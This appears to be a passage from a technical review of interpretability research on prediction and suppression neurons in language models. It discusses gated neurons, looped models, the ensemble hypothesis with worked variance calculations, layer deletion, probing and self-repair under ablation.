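A single gated neuron can both promote and suppress a word, as neuron 31.9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B does with "again". Its output weight points away from forms of "again", so a positive activation makes the word less likely and a negative activation makes it more likely. The gate vector w_gate also points away from "again", while w_in points towards it, so the activation depends on the combination of evidence in the residual stream.

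| Evidence in the residual stream | w_gate · x | w_in · x | Activation | Effect on "again" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly for "again" | slightly negative | positive | weakly negative | raises it |
| Both for and against "again" | positive | positive | positive | lowers it |
| Against "again" | positive | negative | negative | raises it |

The first case occurs after words such as "once", where "again" is a plausible next word. It works only because Swish is slightly below zero for negative inputs. For example, if w_gate · x is −0.5 and w_in · x is 2, Swish gives −0.19 and the activation is −0.38. The output weight points away from "again", so multiplying it by a small negative activation adds a little support for "again". Treating small negative activations as zero would hide this effect.

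Strong positive activations often occur at punctuation, when the actual next word is "meanwhile" or "instead". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the neuron keeps the similar word "again" out of the prediction. Strong negative activations occur in texts with no obvious connection to "again". They tentatively suggest that here the neuron corrects for the kind of interference described earlier, where unrelated content happens to point away from "again".

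The sign rule classifies this as a prediction neuron because the skew and the cosine (−0.72) are both negative. But its largest activation in the sample was positive (5.12, compared with −3.48 for the most negative), and a positive activation suppresses "again". A single label is misleading for such a neuron, and only its activations on real text show how often it promotes a token and how often it suppresses one.

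Gated models also differ from GPT-2 in where neurons' output weights tend to oppose their input weights. In all twelve gated models, the median cosine between w_in and w_out is positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the final layers. In GPT-2, neurons with nearly opposite input and output weights are mostly in the early layers. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that the internal structure of gated models is quite different, so results about individual GPT-2 neurons may not apply to gated models even where the depth pattern does.

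### Looped models

In an ordinary network, the last layers are closest to the output and also run after the most computation. Looped models partly separate these two properties. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* compares its neuron counts for looped models with counts for ordinary ones and finds that the looped models tend to mirror the ordinary ones.

Most of the looped models repeat a block of layers between opening and closing layers that run only once. Their prediction and suppression neurons tend to be in the closing layers. Running a block many times doesn't seem to produce many of these neurons in it, which suggests that closeness to the output matters more than the amount of earlier computation. Some of these models are weaker evidence because researchers made them by adding loops to an existing network, whose last layers may already have contained the neurons.

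Ouro's neurons are in the repeated block because the model repeats all 24 of its layers, four times in training, and has no separate closing layers. Training also adds up the prediction loss from each pass, which trains the model to form a usable prediction at the end of every pass. The next pass then starts from a residual stream that already favours particular tokens.

Blayney and colleagues saw signs that the early layers undo this. They used the logit lens to read answers to multiple-choice science questions from each layer of Ouro. In the later passes, accuracy fell and then recovered, as if the model had to turn its prediction back into a more general representation before refining it again.

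## When suppression neurons fire, and whether the neurons form an ensemble

Suppression neurons fire much more often when the next token belongs to the class whose logits they lower. For example, a neuron that lowers the logits of years fires far more often before a year than before other tokens. Gurnee and colleagues noticed this in GPT-2 medium when they split neurons' activations by the token that came next. It looks like a fault, because the neuron seems to lower the logit of the correct token.

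They suggest that these neurons fire when it is plausible, but not certain, that the next token belongs to the class. A sentence that begins "She moved to Leeds in" might continue with a year, a month or "search of work". A neuron that fires when a year is plausible will fire before most years, because most years occur where a year is plausible.

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a year is plausible in 5% of contexts, and the next token is a year in 40% of those and in 0.1% of the others. Suppose also that the neuron fires in 80% of the plausible contexts and 1% of the others, whatever the next token is. A million contexts would then divide as follows.

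| Contexts | Year follows | Neuron fires | Other token follows | Neuron fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year plausible | 20,000 | 16,000 | 30,000 | 24,000 |
| Year not plausible | 950 | 10 | 949,050 | 9,490 |

The neuron fires before 76% of years and only 3% of other tokens. But a year follows only 32% of its firings, so when the neuron suppresses year tokens, a year would usually have been the wrong prediction.

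The example shows that this explanation would account for the pattern, but Gurnee and colleagues offer it as an intuition and don't test it. A neuron that fired only when years were already the leading candidates would produce a similar pattern.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a similar pattern in grammar. It identifies five "anti-agreement" neurons, which push the prediction away from the verb form that agrees with the subject. Four of them fire mainly when the subject is plural. One has an average activation of 1.36 after plural subjects and −0.05 after singular ones. Fixing any one of the five at its average activation increased the model's preference for the correct verb by 2.7–7.0%, so these neurons do suppress the correct verb form.

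### How lowering the right answer can help

Suppose the earlier layers give years a log-odds of 3, which is a probability of 95%, and a suppression neuron lowers this to 2, or 88%. If a year follows in 88% of such contexts, the neuron has made the model better calibrated, meaning that its probabilities more closely match how often the predicted tokens occur.

The neuron also lowers the average loss from 0.41 to 0.37, although it makes the prediction worse in the 88% of cases where a year follows. In those cases the loss rises from 0.05 to 0.13, and in the rest it falls from 3.05 to 2.13. The neuron lowers the average loss only if the model would otherwise be overconfident. If a year followed in 95% of these contexts, the same suppression would raise the average loss from 0.19 to 0.22.

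Lowering the leading candidate's probability also spreads out the distribution. In this example, the entropy of the choice between a year and anything else rises from 0.19 to 0.37. Lowering a weak rival's probability makes the prediction more definite. Late suppression can therefore sharpen or flatten a prediction. Geva and colleagues saw strong pushes against the leading candidate in the last two layers of GPT-2, which would tend to flatten the prediction.

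This affects how we read a result from *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), which studied the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small. The paper identified seven neurons that tend to fire when the next token is easy to predict. When all seven fired, the layer lowered the probability of the actual next token by 0.020 on average, and Balogh called the layer counterproductive in those cases. But the layer also moved that token into first place more often than out of it (7,674 times against 3,530). In the example above, the loss improves even though the average probability given to the actual outcome falls from 0.84 to 0.79, so a lower average probability doesn't by itself show that a layer does harm.

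### The ensemble hypothesis

GPT-2 medium has many prediction and suppression neurons for the same token class. Gurnee and colleagues take this, together with the firing pattern, as evidence that the neurons form an ensemble. Under this hypothesis, each neuron makes a noisy estimate of whether the next token is, for example, a year. If the neurons' errors are partly independent, the errors tend to cancel, and the combined estimate is more robust and better calibrated than any single neuron's.

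How much they gain depends on the correlation between the errors. Suppose that n estimates each have error variance s² and that every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of their sum is ns² + n(n − 1)rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

s² [(1 − r)/n + r]

The table shows how much of a single neuron's error variance remains.

| Correlation between errors | 10 neurons | 100 neurons |
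|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 50.5% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 90.1% |

Adding neurons reduces only the first term. At a correlation of 0.5, ten neurons remove less than half of the variance, and ninety more remove hardly any of the rest. Some positive correlation is likely, because the neurons are trained on the same text and read the same residual stream. But a neuron in a later layer can read what earlier neurons have written and correct it, which could make the correlation negative. With two neurons and a correlation of −0.5, a quarter of the variance remains, compared with half if the errors are independent.

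The formula applies to neurons that push in the same direction. If a prediction neuron and a suppression neuron fire together, their shared errors cancel, but so does part of their shared signal. A mixed group could still be useful if its members respond to somewhat different evidence, but the formula doesn't measure how useful.

Gurnee and colleagues did not report error correlations. They showed that several neurons affect the same class and that each neuron's activation is related to whether a token of that class comes next. Both would be true even if the neurons made exactly the same mistakes, so their study did not test the main assumption of the hypothesis.

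### Near-duplicate neurons

Many universal neurons have near-duplicates in the same model. For instance, Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that respond to the token marking the beginning of a text. They note that this duplication seems wasteful, since a single neuron with a larger output weight could have the same effect. Ensembling is one of five explanations they consider.

Another possible explanation is weight decay, the penalty on large weights during training, which may encourage a model to spread a computation over several neurons. This doesn't always lower the penalty, because splitting a neuron into two identical ones, each with half the output weights, halves the penalty on the output weights but doubles it on the input weights. Dropout could also favor duplicates, but these models apply it to the output of the whole MLP layer, not to single neurons. The duplicates might also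 be left over from earlier in training. Or the neurons might only look like duplicates because they respond to the same common feature but to different rare ones.

Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons' input and output weights and found very few literal copies. They think this supports two of the explanations, ensembling and different rare features. Weight similarity can't distinguish between these two, because neurons with different weights could either make usefully independent errors or respond to unrelated things. They add that redundancy may be fairly small overall, since universal neurons resemble each other much more than other neurons do. Many of the copies are in the first two layers, so the copies are only indirect evidence about late neurons.

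Balogh measured how often neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small fire together, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one does. Five neurons that push towards common words such as "the" and "and" had similarities of 0.91 to 0.998. Balogh treats the highest figure as far above chance, because two independent neurons that each fire 95% of the time would score about 0.90. But these neurons fire on 90–100% of the tokens in question, and two independent neurons that each fire on 99.9% would also score 0.998.

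There is clearer evidence that two suppression neurons in the same layer tend to fire together. Their similarity is 0.889, but independent firing would give at most 0.79, because neurons in their group fire on at most 88% of the tokens. This doesn't show how correlated their errors are, since good estimators of the same thing should fire together.

### Deleting, swapping and repeating layers

Lad and colleagues looked for signs of an ensemble by deleting one layer at a time or swapping two neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy in predicting the top token. Swapping layers did less harm than deleting one. Changes to the first layer were catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two was catastrophic in some, though GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

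They combine this with other measurements to propose four stages of inference.

| Stage | Proposed work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combines tokens into words and names | Early attention concentrates on nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds features of meaning | Classifiers identify word senses best from middle layers |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate next tokens | Prediction neurons become common and intermediate predictions approach the final one |
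| Residual sharpening | Removes features that add noise to the prediction | Suppression neurons become common and MLP outputs grow |

The boundaries are approximate, and Lad and colleagues note that a single layer may belong to more than one stage. In *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), the version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Lad, Lee and colleagues call the scheme a hypothesis.

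The models are robust to layer deletion, but this is weak evidence that prediction and suppression neurons form an ensemble. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so deleting one leaves the earlier contributions in place. Lad and colleagues attribute the robustness partly to this design. The robust layers also include some before the midpoint, where prediction and suppression neurons are scarce. And deleting a layer removes its attention heads as well as its neurons.

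Another measurement by Lad and colleagues is some evidence against a large ensemble spread across layers. They compared the output directions of neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B and found that these became nearly perpendicular in the later layers, which they interpret as a sign of specialisation. If the same large group of token classes dominated successive layers, the outputs should point in more similar directions. Small groups of neurons for a class such as years could still overlap without much effect on a layer's total output.

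To study the last stage, researchers ran a block of five layers twice. Repeating blocks in the second half of the network lowered the entropy of the final prediction, and repeating blocks at 80–90% of the depth also improved results on some benchmarks. This suggests that late layers as a whole make predictions more definite. It doesn't show that suppression neurons are responsible, because the repeated blocks also contain attention heads and prediction neurons, which are most common at about the same depth.

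### Probes for "-ing"

Lad and colleagues also tested groups of neurons directly. They chose 32 prediction and suppression neurons that strongly affect tokens ending in "-ing", and trained linear probes (simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of their inputs) to predict from the neurons' activations whether the next token would end in "-ing". Half of the examples had an "-ing" token next. Some probes used a single neuron each, and others used the best k neurons together.

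The single neurons that best predicted "-ing" were suppression neurons, and probes on them did about as well as the model's own predictions. This fits their firing pattern, since a neuron that fires when "-ing" is plausible is a good indicator that "-ing" will follow. But suppression neurons also tend to be in later layers than prediction neurons, after the model has done more of its computation, so the result may be due more to depth than to suppression.

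Probes on groups of neurons did better than probes on single neurons, and sometimes better than the model. If that gain holds on new examples, the neurons can't all carry the same information. This result is the closest Lad and colleagues come to showing that the neurons' errors are partly independent. But a probe with more inputs has an advantage, because it can give each neuron whatever weight works best and ignore the unhelpful ones. Lad and colleagues don't describe a control with 32 randomly chosen neurons from the same layers, so we don't know whether prediction and suppression neurons gain more from being combined than other late neurons do.

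The comparison with the model is also uneven. The probe learns to answer one yes-or-no question on examples where the answer is "yes" half the time, while the model chooses among all tokens and can't adjust to that proportion. A model might give "-ing" tokens a combined probability of 30%, which helps answer the yes-or-no question, and still rank some other token first.

A probe shows what information the neurons contain, but the model may use that information differently from the probe. The model combines the neurons through their fixed output weights, and a suppression neuron's weights lower the probability of the class that its activation predicts.

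### Self-repair and the limits of ablation

Gurnee and colleagues warn that removing a neuron to test whether it matters can mislead if similar neurons do the same work or if neurons consistently cancel each other. Later parts of the network may also compensate for the removal, an effect known as self-repair.

McGrath and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that removing one attention layer could cause a later one to compensate, and that late MLP layers tend to lower the leading token's logit. This suppression alone can cause self-repair. Suppose a component adds 2 to the logit of "1970" and later suppression removes half of that gain. Removing the component eliminates both the gain of 2 and the suppression of 1, so the logit falls by only 1. The component then looks half as important as it is, even though no other component has taken over its function.

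In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads in several model families and found that self-repair was common but incomplete, and varied a lot between prompts. Part of it came from the final normalisation, and part from small sets of neurons that suppressed the prediction less once the head was removed. Self-repair is therefore not evidence for an ensemble unless we know which mechanism produced it.

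Removing neurons in groups avoids some of these problems. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* tested all five anti-agreement neurons together, and the model's preference for the correct verb grew by 24.7%. The single-neuron effects ranged from 2.7% to 7.0%, so their sum must be between 17.8% and 30.7%. The joint effect is within that range, so the effects seem roughly additive, as one would expect if none of the neurons compensated for the others.

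In GPT-2 small, the effects are less additive. Balogh switched off three groups of neurons in the last layer and recorded the change in perplexity, a measure of prediction error that rises with the loss. Switching off the ten neurons that Balogh describes as suppressing wrong candidates changed perplexity the most.

| Neurons switched off | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|
| 5 that favour common words | +0.2% |
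| 10 that suppress wrong candidates | +1.3% |
| 5 that detect boundaries in the text | −0.3% |
| All 20 | +2.1% |

The separate effects add up to 1.2%, much less than the joint effect. Some of the neurons may therefore compensate for others, as in an ensemble. No later layer can compensate, because this is the last MLP layer, but the final normalisation and the softmax could also make the effects combine non-additively.

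### Suppression outside single neurons

Attention heads can suppress tokens too. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall and colleagues studied a head in GPT-2 small that acts when earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text. The head attends to that earlier token and lowers its logit, which reduces indiscriminate copying and improves calibration. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracked groups of copying and suppressing heads through the training of a 160M-parameter model, using a task that involves choosing between names. The copying heads were already harmful at the earliest checkpoint tested, while the suppressing heads became reliably helpful only later. This fits the idea that suppression develops as a correction, though the study covers heads, not neurons.

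Layers may commonly correct each other. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream in five of seven open models. If late neurons respond to earlier ones in this way, their errors aren't independent, so treating each neuron as a separate vote would be misleading.

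In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of an apparent late suppression in Qwen3-4B, a newer 36-layer model. They asked the model whether goals such as cooking dinner or becoming a top chef were short-term or long-term. Using activation patching on 160 pairs of prompts, they copied activity from a prompt with one answer into a prompt with the other and measured the log probabilities of "short" and "long".

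Attention layers mostly raised the answer that belonged to the copied activity and barely lowered the other answer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues therefore expected the late MLP layers to suppress the other answer. But the MLP layers with the most consistent effects also mainly raised the matching answer, and no single late MLP layer lowered the other answer enough to explain the total suppression. One layer lowered the other answer in one direction of the test and raised it in the other direction. They concluded that the suppression was the sum of many small contributions from attention and MLP layers.

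Some of the apparent suppression may be a side effect of promotion. If two answers share nearly all the probability, raising one lowers the other. As the log-odds of the matching answer rise from −4 to 0, its log probability rises by 3.3 and that of the other answer falls by only 0.7. From 0 to 4, the matching answer rises by 0.7 and the other falls by 3.3. Steady promotion would therefore look like promotion at first and suppression later, which is roughly the order that Rios-Sialer and colleagues observed. It would not explain why "short" took longer to fall than "long". Patching whole layers can't rule out individual suppression neurons, since other neurons in the same layer may cancel their effects.
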